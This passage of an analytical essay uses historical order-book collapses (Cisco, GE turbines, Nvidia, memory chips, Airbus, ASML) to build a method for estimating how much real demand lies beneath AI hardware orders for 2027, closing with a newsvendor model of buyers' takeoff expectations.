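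Cisco's customers could cancel orders without a significant penalty. The company also warned investors that long waits might lead customers to place the same order through several of its sales channels. Theory predicts heavy over-ordering under these conditions.

Cisco (2001) reported that sales in the quarter to January 2001 were still 55% higher than a year earlier, but only 3.5% higher than in the previous quarter. Its inventory had doubled in six months, and customers were taking 47 days to pay instead of 37. According to Dataquest's *Cisco’s Comeback*, chief executive John Chambers projected 50% annual growth until February 6, then lowered his projection only to 30%. On April 16, Cisco (2001) announced that revenue would fall by about 30% in a single quarter. It still expected its market to grow by 30 to 50% a year in the long term.

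Chambers had assured investors that Cisco's computer systems could forecast demand with great precision. The systems tracked orders closely, but the orders were misleading. Techdirt's *What Went Wrong At Cisco* (2001), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, adds that Cisco planned to use the slowdown to catch up on deliveries. The parts it had bought for this became surplus stock.

Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for this stock and for parts it had committed to buy (Cisco, 2001). It later reversed $187 million, mainly because settling with suppliers cost less than expected. By July it had settled commitments for $129 million less than the $329 million it had set aside for them, so its suppliers received about 61% of what Cisco had expected to pay them.

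Some of Cisco's customers were new telephone and internet carriers with weak finances, and Cisco had lent money to several of them. It had $475 million of these loans outstanding at the end of 2000, according to eWeek. Cisco's competitors and their suppliers made similar mistakes. CFO magazine lists Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase among the companies that wrote down unsalable inventory in early 2001.

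Cisco's backlog, measured on the same definition, fell by 40% in the year to September 2001. E-Commerce Times put it at about $1.4 billion a year later, down another 30%. Quarterly sales fell from $6.7 billion to $4.3 billion by July 2001, and Cisco (2001) reported a slight recovery that autumn.

Demand for networking grew in the long run, but far more slowly than Cisco had expected. Cisco's *2010 Annual Report* (2010) gives revenue of just over $40 billion, up about 7% a year from 2001. At 30% a year, revenue would have reached $236 billion. The carriers had also built too early. According to Meyer's *A 25-Year Déjà Vu Back to 9/10 (Not 9/11)*, less than 10% of installed optical fiber was in use by 2002.

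### US gas turbines, 1998–2004

In the late 1990s, independent power companies rushed to build gas plants in the United States. RICHES's *Footnote to History* puts annual turbine sales during this boom at more than 60 GW, compared with 9 or 10 GW at the peak of the previous boom. Turbine makers rationed their factory space and made customers sign reservation agreements and pay non-refundable deposits, much as they do now.

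Developers planned far more power plants than the growth in electricity use could justify. Schaal writes in *Why it happened?* that they intended to add 380 GW to a 750 GW system, in an industry that grew by 2 to 3% a year. At that rate, demand would have taken 14 to 21 years to catch up, unless the new plants replaced old ones.

GE, the largest turbine maker, changed its forecast within seven months. In December 2001, chief executive Jeff Immelt thought orders might decline "a little" in 2002, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). CNN Money (2002) reported that by March his chief financial officer was telling investors how GE's other businesses would make up for falling turbine sales. In July, GE (2002) forecast that US turbine orders and shipments would drop by 80% or more over the next two years.

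GE's power business had its best year in 2002. It shipped 323 large gas turbines, according to GE (2003), and its operating profit rose by 29%. But GE's *Form 10-K* for that year shows that new orders fell from $24.5 billion to $14.2 billion and the backlog fell from $28.9 billion to $16.7 billion.

These figures allow a rough estimate of cancellations. The business had revenue of $22.9 billion, including the effect of about $0.9 billion in cancellation fees. Without the fees, the backlog should have ended the year at

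$28.9 billion + $14.2 billion − $22.0 billion = $21.1 billion

It was $4.4 billion lower, so customers cancelled roughly 15% of the opening backlog in one year. The true share could be higher because some revenue came from parts and repairs that may never have entered the backlog.

GE expected the fees to cover what it had spent on every cancelled contract, plus part of the lost profit. The deposits and fees protected GE from losses but did not stop customers from cancelling. In February 2003, the power company Calpine's suppliers agreed to rewrite its contracts, giving it the option to cancel 87 gas turbines and 44 steam turbines and cutting its commitments by $3.4 billion, according to ECOreporter's *Calpine cuts capital commitments by $3.4 billion* (2003).

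Customers' advance payments showed signs of trouble at GE while its earnings were still growing. They added $3.4 billion to company-wide operating cash flow in 2001, but figures from GE (2002) imply that they reduced it by $3.9 billion in the first nine months of 2002, because GE was using up old deposits faster than it received new ones.

Turbine factories were the last to slow down. GE's plant in Greenville, South Carolina, shipped 244 turbines in 2002 and expected to ship 120 in 2003, with another 50% drop likely in 2004, according to The Electricity Forum (2003). Voges (2003) told investors in *Sustaining profitability in changing markets* that Siemens expected a similar decline, from 114 turbines in fiscal 2002 to between 30 and 40 in 2004.

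US power plant completions and cancellations peaked together in 2002, so an analyst who followed only completions would have seen a boom. Companies completed a record 54 GW that year and cancelled or suspended more than 175 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Plant construction hits record levels*.

Turbine makers waited more than 20 years for US demand to return. S&P Global puts average US orders at less than 10 GW a year over the past two decades and at 51 GW in 2025. Orders stayed low for most of that time, but the gas plants already built ran much more often once shale drilling had made gas cheap. Gas rose from about 16% of US electricity generation in 2000 to about 43% in 2023.

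### Nvidia in 2018 and 2022

In 2017 and early 2018, cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming graphics cards. Nvidia couldn't tell exactly how many, because it sold mostly through card makers and retailers. When cryptocurrency prices fell, the card makers and retailers were left with unsold cards. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 46% in one quarter, from $1.76 billion to $0.95 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted that the stock was taking longer to clear than he had expected. Nvidia's own inventory charge was only $57 million, because other companies owned most of the surplus.

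The 2022 glut cost Nvidia more because it had committed to buying more from suppliers. During the chip shortage, these commitments rose from about $2.5 billion in January 2021 to $9 billion a year later. Gaming sales then fell again, and in August 2022 Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, $1.4 billion below its May forecast. It recorded about $2 billion in charges over two quarters, mostly for surplus inventory and purchase commitments.

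Some of those charges were for data center products. By the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia couldn't make enough data center chips. Its commitments had been too large for demand in 2022 and were far too small for 2023. Nvidia was the company closest to the market, yet it didn't anticipate an AI boom that was less than a year away.

### The chip shortage of 2020–2023

Carmakers cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, then found that electronics companies had taken the capacity. By spring 2022, the average wait for a chip was 27 weeks, roughly double the usual level, according to the brokerage Susquehanna. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, expected the shortage to last into 2024.

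The chip shortage ended at different times for different products. Makers of PCs and phones had too many chips by the middle of 2022, while carmakers and factories were still short of them. The average lead time was near its peak when Nvidia announced its losses, so it did not show the collapse that had already begun in part of the market.

Microchip, which makes simple processors for cars, appliances and industrial machines, offered priority to customers that placed 12 months of orders they could not cancel. When these customers had too much stock in 2023, Microchip let many of them postpone deliveries, and it later ended the program. Its quarterly sales fell 58%, from $2.29 billion in the middle of 2023 to $0.97 billion in early 2025. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, also adjusted long-term agreements, accepting payments from some customers in place of promised purchases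 and giving others more time. Suppliers hoped to sell to these customers for decades, so they had little to gain from forcing chips on them.

Cisco also went through this shortage, with a very different result from 2001. Cisco's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) reported record product orders and a record backlog at fiscal year-end. Cisco said cancellations stayed below pre-pandemic levels, and its revenue rose 11% the next year as it filled those orders. But the low cancellation rate did not mean that customers would keep ordering at the same pace. In the quarter to October 2023, new product orders were 20% lower than a year earlier because customers were still installing what they had received.

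Worldwide chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023, to $527 billion, then reached a record $628 billion in 2024. For the industry as a whole, the order books were inaccurate mainly about when sales would grow.

### The memory booms that ended in 2018 and 2022

Most memory buyers at the time had short contracts, and the longer agreements were easy to renegotiate. Buyers could buy less in a glut without formally cancelling anything, so prices show these reversals better than backlogs do.

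In 2018, memory executives argued that data center demand had made their industry less cyclical. But cloud companies had stockpiled memory, and late that year they paused their purchases. TrendForce's contract price for a common PC memory chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 in July 2019. SK hynix's operating profit fell 87% in a year.

The next decline began slowly. The price of the same chip peaked at $4.10 in the summer of 2021, was still above $3 a year later, and fell to $1.30 by September 2023. SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won that year. In both cases, buyers eventually needed more memory than they had bought at the peak, but the memory makers had misjudged the timing and lost money or most of their profit while they waited.

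### The H100 shortage of 2023

The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Packaging capacity was the main limit on supply, and in September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, expected it to stay tight for about 18 months. In early 2024, UBS analysts estimated that the wait for an H100 had already fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months.

This looked like the start of a glut, but Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose from $14.5 billion in October 2023 to $22.6 billion in April 2024, and to $30.8 billion by that October. Multiplying the wait by monthly revenue gives a rough size for the queue. If the wait fell from 9.5 to 3.5 months,

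before: 9.5 × ($14.5 billion ÷ 3) ≈ $46 billion

after: 3.5 × ($22.6 billion ÷ 3) ≈ $26 billion

The queue shrank by more than 40% while sales grew by more than half. These amounts are approximate because they treat all data center revenue as H100 revenue. Some of the $20 billion decline in the queue may have come from buyers cancelling duplicate orders once chips became easier to get. But the wait shortened mainly because output rose, and a new queue soon formed for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

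### Two order books that held

Airbus had orders for 7,482 aircraft at the end of 2019, equal to 8.7 years of deliveries at that year's rate. The pandemic then grounded most of the world's airliners. Airlines cancelled only 115 Airbus orders in 2020, or 1.5% of the backlog, but they postponed many more, and deliveries fell by 34%, from 863 to 566.

Airbus's output fell faster than its backlog during the worst slump in the history of air travel, so its calculated lead time (backlog divided by annual output) grew by four years, to 12.7 years at the end of 2020. By 2024 the backlog had passed its pre-slump level, so customers' error had mostly been about when they would need the planes.

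Airlines pay large advances and can lose their delivery slots if they cancel. An aircraft is also easy to move to another customer. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines cancelled and postponed deliveries, yet GE's leasing business had 99% of its 1,161 aircraft on lease at the end of 2002. Even so, Boeing's order book shrank by more than 1,000 aircraft in 2020, partly because long delays to the grounded 737 MAX gave customers the right to cancel.

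ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It had a backlog of €40.4 billion at the end of 2022, when memory makers were already cutting investment. Its annual results allow the same check as GE's:

| Year | Opening backlog | New orders | Machines sold | Expected closing backlog | Reported closing backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
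| 2023 | €40.4 billion | €20.0 billion | €21.9 billion | €38.5 billion | about €39 billion |
| 2024 | €39 billion | €18.9 billion | €21.8 billion | €36.1 billion | about €36 billion |

Customers cancelled almost none of their ASML orders over the two years, but new orders fell by 35% in 2023, and Chinese chipmakers took some of the machines that other customers had postponed. The order book held up partly because no other company could supply these machines, and partly because another buyer was ready for each open slot.

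### The cases side by side

| Case | Peak wait or backlog | Cancelled, deferred or lost | Speed of the turn | Did demand arrive later? | Main error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco, 2000–01 | 26 weeks for some products | Backlog fell 40% in a year | About 5 months | Yes, but far below forecasts | Quantity and timing |
| US gas turbines, 1998–2004 | 1.4 years of revenue at GE | About 15% of GE's backlog in 2002 | 7 months | Only after 20 years | Quantity and timing |
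| Nvidia, 2018 | Unsold cards at retailers | Gaming revenue fell 46% | One quarter | Yes, within two years | Quantity |
| Nvidia, 2022 | $9 billion of supply commitments | About $2 billion of charges | One quarter | Yes, mostly for other products | Timing and product |
| Chip shortage, 2020–23 | 27 weeks on average | Microchip's sales fell 58% | Months to two years, by product | Yes, by 2024 overall | Timing |
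| Memory, 2018 | No comparable figure | Price fell 64% | 10 months | Yes | Timing |
| Memory, 2022 | No comparable figure | Price fell 68% | Two years | Yes | Timing |
| Nvidia H100, 2023 | 8–11 months | No large cancellations known | Wait fell within months | Yes, immediately | None |
| Airbus, 2020 | 8.7 years of deliveries | 1.5% cancelled, deliveries fell 34% | Weeks | Yes | Timing |
| ASML, 2022–24 | 1.8 years of machine sales | Almost nothing cancelled | New orders fell 35% in a year | Yes | None |

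Deposits and binding terms did not distinguish the order books that held up from those that failed. Turbine buyers had paid non-refundable deposits and Microchip's customers had signed orders they could not cancel, yet both groups got out of many of their commitments. The order books that held up, at Airbus and ASML, also had customers who could expect to use the product for decades, or other buyers waiting for it. Contract terms mostly determined who bore the loss when orders fell through. GE collected fees from its customers, while Cisco absorbed the loss itself because its customers were free to back out.

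Cancellation rates don't fully show how much an order book overstated demand. Airbus's customers postponed deliveries, memory buyers bought less, and Cisco's customers in 2022 accepted everything they had ordered and then stopped ordering. These outcomes make a backlog almost as misleading for forecasting demand as cancellations do. New orders after the peak are a better test of whether customers needed what they had bought.

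### What changed first in a reversal

Lead times did not reliably fall before cancellations. Cisco was quoting lead times of 26 weeks only months before its revenue collapsed, and Airbus's calculated wait grew during its slump. The H100's lead time fell sharply without a slump. The pattern roughly held only in the chip shortage, when average waits began to shorten in the second half of 2022, about a year before Microchip's sales started to fall.

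The reversals at Cisco and GE followed a more consistent sequence. Customers' finances weakened first, as investors stopped funding new telephone carriers and independent power companies. New orders then slowed. At Cisco, unsold inventory and unpaid customer bills grew while sales were still at a record, and customers' advance payments to GE shrank while its profits were rising. Executives lowered their forecasts slightly at first and then sharply. Cancellations and write-offs became public only after that, and the factories cut production last.

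In both cases, an outsider watching revenue, deliveries or the backlog would have noticed the change late. Inventory, payment times and advance payments changed earlier, and companies publish these figures every quarter. But they can give false alarms. Cisco's inventory would also have grown if the company had been preparing for real demand, as its managers believed it was.

An order book can accurately reflect what insiders expect and still be a poor forecast. Insiders were usually sincere. Chambers expected growth of 50% a year, and Cisco bought parts to match. Turbine customers paid deposits on plants they intended to build. Both overestimated demand. Nvidia underestimated it in late 2022, when it wrote off data center stock just before demand surged.

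Ten cases are too few to say how often a large backlog fails, and this is not a random sample. Collapses attract attention and lead to write-offs and analysis, while order books that turn into deliveries rarely become case studies. Airbus and ASML are included because their records are unusually good, which biases the sample in the other direction. Nvidia's 2022 glut, the chip shortage, the second memory boom and ASML's backlog all belong to the same pandemic cycle, so these cases are not independent. Seven of the ten cases involve semiconductors, and only the turbine case covers power equipment.

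## How to estimate the demand beneath the orders

Some earlier order books turned almost entirely into deliveries and others collapsed within months, so no fixed discount will correct them all. An analyst can narrow the range of demand estimates by sorting orders by firmness, removing duplicates, converting the rest into one unit and then checking for signs that buyers ordered too much. Nvidia's hardware for 2027 is a good worked example because Nvidia publishes more figures than its rivals.

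### Sort orders by what the buyer loses by leaving

A customer can drop a forecast without losing money, but it loses the full price if it abandons prepaid goods. The ranges below are rough conversion rates, meaning the share of orders that suppliers deliver in the year the buyer first requested, so an order postponed to a later year counts as undelivered.

| Kind of order | Cost of leaving | Conversion rate | Basis |
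| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | Some trust | 40–80% | 53% of soft orders became firm in the study by Terwiesch and colleagues |
| Letter of intent | Reputation | 40–80% | No direct evidence, so the same as a forecast |
| Refundable reservation | Place in the queue | 50–90% | Few GE Vernova customers have left, but no slump has tested them |
| Order with a deposit | The deposit | 60–98% | GE's turbines after 2001, Airbus in 2020 |
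| Take-or-pay | The full price, if the supplier insists | 65–98% | Microchip and GlobalFoundries let customers postpone or renegotiate |
| Prepaid | The full price | 90–100% | Judgment |

The range for deposits, for example, can be derived from past turbine and aircraft orders. GE's customers cancelled about 15% of its turbine backlog in 2002. At that rate, 61% of the orders would survive after three years (0.85³). Airbus lost only 1.5% of its orders in 2020, which suggests the upper end of the range. But it delivered 34% fewer aircraft than in 2019, so its figure for a single year's deliveries would be near the bottom.

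The ranges overlap because contract terms in the earlier cases mostly determined who paid for a mistake. Averaging the two ends of each range would be misleading because a slump pushes every kind of order towards its low end at once. It is better to calculate a good case and a bad case separately.

At the end of 2025, for example, GE Vernova had 40 GW of firm turbine orders and 43 GW of reservations. Treating the firm orders as orders with deposits and the reservations as refundable gives

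bad case: 40 × 60% + 43 × 50% ≈ 46 GW

good case: 40 × 98% + 43 × 90% ≈ 78 GW

The published total was 83 GW, so the good case is close to it and the bad case is little more than half.

Orders can also fail for political reasons, even when the buyer has paid a large deposit. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that sizable purchase orders from China had "never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Orders that depend on an export license need a separate estimate. Nvidia now excludes sales of data center processors to China from its forecasts.

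### Remove duplicates

A developer may apply for grid connections in several places and reserve turbines from two makers, all for a single data center. The correction is

distinct capacity = total capacity in the queues ÷ average number of places per project

If projects are of equal size, and 30% of them hold two places while the rest hold one, the average is 1.3 places per project and 23% of the total is duplicate. Nobody publishes this average for turbines, but an analyst can estimate it by tracing a sample of sites through public filings.

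Chips are easy to count twice because cloud companies rent from one another. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that hyperscalers were buying capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own construction. Suppose an AI lab rents a gigawatt from a hyperscaler, which rents it from a neocloud. The lab announces the gigawatt, the hyperscaler includes it in its capacity plans, and the neocloud orders the chips for it. Adding the three figures gives 3 GW, though only 1 GW is being built.

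It is safest to count chips where they are installed, because the same chips can appear in more than one company's commitments. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 GW of Nvidia hardware, but much of that hardware will appear in other companies' orders. Adding the cloud industry's backlog of more than $2 trillion would also double-count demand, because the backlog consists of customers' promises to rent computing, and the cloud companies will serve those customers with equipment they are already ordering.

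An order for memory appears in both the buyer's supply commitments and the seller's contracted sales, so adding the two can count it twice. Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments in October, and Micron had about $150 billion of contracted sales a month earlier. Together they represent about $540 billion of orders if Nvidia has no contract with Micron, and $390 billion if all of Micron's contracts are with Nvidia. Neither company discloses the overlap. The buyers' figures are a better measure of AI demand because memory makers also sign agreements with phone makers and carmakers.

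### Convert everything to gigawatts for 2027

An AI data center needs packaged processors, memory and power, so the scarcest of them limits how much capacity companies can install. To compare them, an analyst has to convert the figures for each to the same unit and year. For example, Nvidia's figure of 1.5 million processors for 4.25 gigawatts works out to about 2.8 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the networking and cooling.

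Packaging gives the highest figure. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to want 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, of which about 100,000 are for server processors. The other 1.1 million would make accelerators for 41 GW, using the assumptions of four-reticle packages and a 95% yield. Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping each change, brings the figure down by more than half:

| Assumption | Nvidia accelerators in 2027 |
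| --- | --- |
| Nvidia gets all the wafers it wants | 41 GW |
| TSMC supplies 2 million of the 2.7 million wafers that all customers want, and cuts everyone equally | 31 GW |
| Each package needs five reticles instead of four | 24 GW |
| The yield is 85% instead of 95% | 22 GW |
| Chips take three months to get from packaging to a working data center | 19 GW |

Memory makers don't publish their HBM output, so the memory estimate relies on growth rates. Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2027 correspond to about 15.7 GW, and SK hynix expects buyers to get about 25% more DRAM in 2027. If Nvidia's memory supply grows at that rate, and each gigawatt uses as much memory as before, Nvidia can equip 20 GW. If AI companies keep outbidding phone and PC makers and Nvidia gets 50% more, it can equip 24 GW. Switching to eight-layer stacks, which hold less memory, would raise that to about 26 GW.

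Nvidia's sales forecast for fiscal 2028 corresponds to 17 GW if it earns $40 billion per gigawatt. The same revenue covers 23 GW if Nvidia earns only $30 billion per gigawatt because many customers buy their networking or server processors elsewhere, and 16 GW if price increases raise the figure to $44 billion. Nvidia had already contracted for part of this supply. Its payments due in fiscal 2028 totaled $87 billion as of July and perhaps $150 billion as of October, and supplying a gigawatt costs Nvidia about $11 billion.

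| Series | Nvidia hardware for 2027 | Assumption that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging | 19–41 GW | Package size and TSMC's expansion |
| Memory | 20–26 GW | AI's share of new supply |
| Nvidia's sales forecast | 16–23 GW | Revenue per gigawatt |
| Supply already under contract | 8–14 GW | New commitments since July |

Padding could account for at most about a quarter of the wafers in the packaging forecast. The forecast appears to cover 2.4 times as much hardware as Nvidia expects to sell, but ordinary assumptions about package sizes, yields and delays explain most of the difference. Only the drop from 41 to 31 GW comes from customers wanting more than TSMC can make, and some or all of that excess may be real demand that TSMC can't meet.

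The sales forecast has the lowest range of the three series that cover the whole year. It isn't independent of the other two, because Nvidia based it on the packaging and memory it expects to receive.

Turbine orders don't fit into this comparison. GE Vernova probably shipped about 17 GW of turbines in 2026. If those turbines start running in 2027 and 28 to 60% of them serve data centers, they will supply data centers with 5 to 10 GW. The share is probably lower, because customers ordered most of these machines before data center companies began buying in quantity. Data centers can also use other makers' turbines, existing power plants and spare grid capacity, so the turbine figure doesn't limit what companies can install in 2027.

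A more useful approach is to estimate how much power the planned hardware will need. Nvidia expects the top five hyperscalers to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027, which would pay for about 22 GW at $60 billion per gigawatt. Other customers make up roughly half of Nvidia's data center business and would add about 9 GW. Some of the $1.3 trillion will go to land, turbines and buildings for later years, so a combined total of about 30 GW is a generous estimate for AI as a whole. An analyst can then add up the capacity of the individual sites that will have power in 2027 and compare the sum with this estimate.

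### From supply to demand

The gigawatt figures so far mostly describe what suppliers can deliver. The best starting point for estimating demand is the forecasts that Nvidia collects from its customers. Analysts took these to mean that Nvidia's revenue would grow 100% in fiscal 2028. That would bring it to $848 billion, or 19.7 GW of data center hardware at $40 billion per gigawatt.

Part of this total is on firm order and the rest is only forecast. Nvidia said in August that every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for its newest system, Vera Rubin, but gave no quantities. If f is the share on firm order, c is the conversion rate for forecasts, and customers take 95% of their firm orders, then

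underlying demand = 19.7 GW × (f × 95% + (1 − f) × c)

| Share on firm order (f) | Forecasts convert at 53% | Forecasts convert at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12.1 GW | 16.4 GW |
| 50% | 14.6 GW | 17.2 GW |
| 80% | 17.1 GW | 18.1 GW |

Nvidia expects to supply 17.2 GW. Only the bottom right estimate is clearly above that, so the shortage would disappear if customers took less than about 87% of what they forecast. This result doesn't depend on the revenue per gigawatt, because a different figure would change supply and demand by the same percentage.

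The table's estimates are probably too pessimistic if the boom continues, because the 53% rate partly reflects a collapse in chip demand. Nvidia also reported in August that customers were using all of its hardware in every cloud it supplies. The lower estimates are better read as estimates for a slump.

### Signs of inflated orders in late 2026

By December 2026, there were clear signs of over-ordering in flash storage. They were faint in DRAM and mixed in processors.

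Falling spot prices alongside growing backlogs suggest that buyers with contracts have ordered more than the market needs. 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reports that the spot price of a common DDR5 chip fell 0.7% to $60.33 on November 27, and that a DDR4 chip fell 1%. Changes this small could easily reverse. NAND prices had fallen 3.2% in the latest reading, and contract prices were about to follow. Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, reports that suppliers said demand remained but NAND prices could no longer rise.

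Memory prices are a poor guide to the size of a shortage, though. In *Forecast*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, Pant (2026) expected DRAM supply to fall 6.3% short of demand in 2026 and prices to rise by 125% as a result. That implies a price elasticity of only about 0.08. If buyers had padded their orders by 7%, that alone could explain the whole increase, and cancelling the padding could cut prices by more than half. A crash in memory prices would therefore be weak evidence that demand for AI had collapsed.

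Inventories had grown, but not much faster than sales. Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory in July, or 1.3 times its quarterly cost of revenue, almost the same ratio as in April, and said it was preparing to launch Vera Rubin. The clearest surplus was at the Chinese cloud companies that had cut their storage orders. 권 adds that these companies were earning money from AI later than planned, which is more worrying than their shortage of processors because new chip deliveries won't fix it.

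The hyperscalers were renting more capacity from neoclouds, and North American cloud companies were taking the DRAM that Chinese buyers gave up. Companies that had ordered too many chips would try to resell them or rent them out, so this is good evidence against widespread order padding by the largest buyers. The evidence would be weaker if hyperscalers were renting because their own buildings had no power, since they might then have chips waiting in storage.

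Requests to delay deliveries often come before cancellations. In November, TrendForce reported that supply-chain companies were reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028, and that DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). One reason was that Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds. The review is the most important warning sign outside China because it concerns general expectations for the next two years.

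Customers were also taking longer to pay. Nvidia said the average payment time had risen to 60 days in July, which at that quarter's sales means customers owed it about $63 billion. Cisco's customers also paid more slowly before its sales collapsed, but Nvidia had given the longer terms to customers with good credit, for large purchases shipped over several quarters. Nvidia supports its weaker customers mainly through guarantees, so the guarantee figures are the ones to watch for signs of distress.

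Finally, chips may arrive at buildings that have no power. According to 권, Elon Musk warned on November 21 that delays in starting up data centers could force the AI industry to find hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. At $40 billion per gigawatt, even $200 billion would mean 5 GW of idle Nvidia hardware. Musk was describing a risk, though. TSMC's inspectors had found no serious problem by October, which is better evidence of what had happened so far.

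### Claims of over-ordering

By late November, commentators were discussing a surplus. Forss (2026) argues in the opinion piece *The AI infrastructure paradox* that the industry is over-ordering and under-building, and that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. That is a good reason to rank announcements last, but it doesn't show how many firm orders customers will abandon. The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* reported that investors feared a chip glut and that Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 6% in a day. News about Nvidia's chief executive also affected the share price, so the fall is weak evidence about orders.

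The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*, an AI-assisted article, suggests that the shortage may end when neoclouds can no longer borrow, before new factories catch up with demand. In November, Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan said that funding problems at some companies were unlikely to threaten the growth of AI because neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market.

Kim's figure is less reassuring than it seems. If a 6.3% shortfall is enough to more than double memory prices, losing 8% of demand could turn a shortage into a surplus. Neoclouds also matter more to Nvidia than to the memory market. Nvidia's neocloud partners expected to grow from about 3 GW of installed capacity to 8 GW during 2026, and the extra 5 GW equals almost a third of the hardware Nvidia will sell in fiscal 2027. Hyperscalers might take over the neoclouds' orders, as they did with Chinese DRAM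 orders, but probably only for sites with power.

Suppliers still predict a long shortage. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese seller of memory modules, expects the worst of it to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Team Group, like the memory makers, benefits when buyers believe such forecasts.

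Independent forecasters expect the shortage to ease gradually. In May, TrendForce (2026) forecast DRAM revenue of $903 billion in 2027. Its forecast after the November cut was still 28% higher than the May figure. In July, TrendForce expected server shipments to grow faster in 2027 than the 17% of 2026, and DRAM output to increase substantially only in 2028. The research firm Counterpoint expects memory prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, according to EconoTimes. These forecasts suggest that over-ordering is a greater danger for 2028, when new factories open, than for 2027.

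### How the procedure can fail

Undisclosed contract terms cause the largest measurable error. In the table of Nvidia's demand, raising the share on firm order from 20% to 80% adds 5 GW to the estimate when forecasts convert at 53%. Outsiders don't know that share or the cancellation terms of Nvidia's own supply commitments.

Assigning orders to the wrong year can matter almost as much. Amazon's agreement to install 2 million more Nvidia processors runs from August 2026 to the middle of 2028. At Rubin's power use, those processors would draw 5.7 GW in total, with about 2.8 GW added per year if deliveries are even. An analyst who assigned the whole order to 2027 would double the estimate of Amazon's demand for that year.

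The most dangerous errors are those that all the series share. Suppose that packaging, memory and sales each give an estimate with a typical error of 20%. If the errors are independent, averaging the three reduces the error to about 12%. In general,

error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

where σ is the error of each series, n is the number of series and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, the error of the average is still 19%, so using three series is hardly better than using one.

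The correlation is probably high. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was telling investors the same thing about the next year's needs as he had told suppliers, and that everyone was "on the exact same song sheet". If Nvidia has overestimated its customers' needs, TSMC and the memory makers have been expanding to meet the same mistaken forecast. The gigawatt figures would then agree with one another and all be too high. An analyst needs evidence from outside the supply chain to detect such an error, such as how much AI companies use of the computing they rent and what their own customers pay for it.

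## What the orders say about insiders' expectations

Two companies with the same forecast can place very different orders if one could easily resell a surplus and the other would go bankrupt if it bought too much. Even with a corrected estimate of demand, an analyst therefore can't infer what buyers expect without accounting for what a mistake would cost them.

### The newsvendor model

The newsvendor model is the standard way to allow for those costs. Its name comes from a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few and Co the cost of having one too many. The seller should keep adding copies until the expected gain from one more equals the expected loss, which happens when

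probability that the order covers the need = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

If a missing unit costs three times as much as a surplus one, the buyer should order enough to cover its need in 75% of cases.

Suppose a buyer's median need for chips is 100 units, and the natural logarithm of the need follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a lognormal distribution). The need then has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 165 units and the same chance of falling below 61. This much uncertainty is realistic for an AI lab. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. If those figures are one standard deviation either side of the median, the logarithm of revenue has a standard deviation of 0.46.

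The best order is 100 × e^(0.5z), where z is the point on the bell curve that matches the required probability:

| Buyer | Need covered in | Best order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A missing unit costs three times as much as a surplus one | 75% of cases | 140 |
| The same, but cancelling reduces the cost of a surplus to a fifth | 94% of cases | 215 |
| A surplus unit costs nine times as much as a missing one | 10% of cases | 53 |

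None of these buyers inflates its order or expects a takeoff. They all have the same forecast, yet the largest order is four times the smallest.

Now suppose that buyers also see some chance of an AI takeoff in which they would need about ten times as much:

| Chance of a takeoff | Order if a shortage costs three times as much | Order if a surplus costs nine times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 140 | 53 |
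| 10% | 162 | 54 |
| 20% | 215 | 56 |
| 30% | 620 | 59 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 66 |

The size of an order alone doesn't show how likely the buyer thinks a takeoff is. An order of 215 could come from a buyer that sees no chance of a takeoff but can cancel cheaply, or from one that can't cancel cheaply and puts the chance at 20%. A buyer that fears bankruptcy barely increases its order even if it puts the chance at 50%.

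Anthropic seems to be a cautious buyer of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Taken literally, that implies he considers a surplus nine times as costly as a shortage. He probably meant that Anthropic must be able to pay its bills in such a scenario. That rule is looser but has a similar effect on orders.

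The model also explains why Amodei can expect extremely capable AI within a few years and still not buy as much compute as possible. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he was confident about the technology but unsure how long the revenue would take to follow, perhaps one year and at most five. A lab that bought enough compute for the earliest date could go bankrupt if the revenue came later.

### What each group of insiders knows

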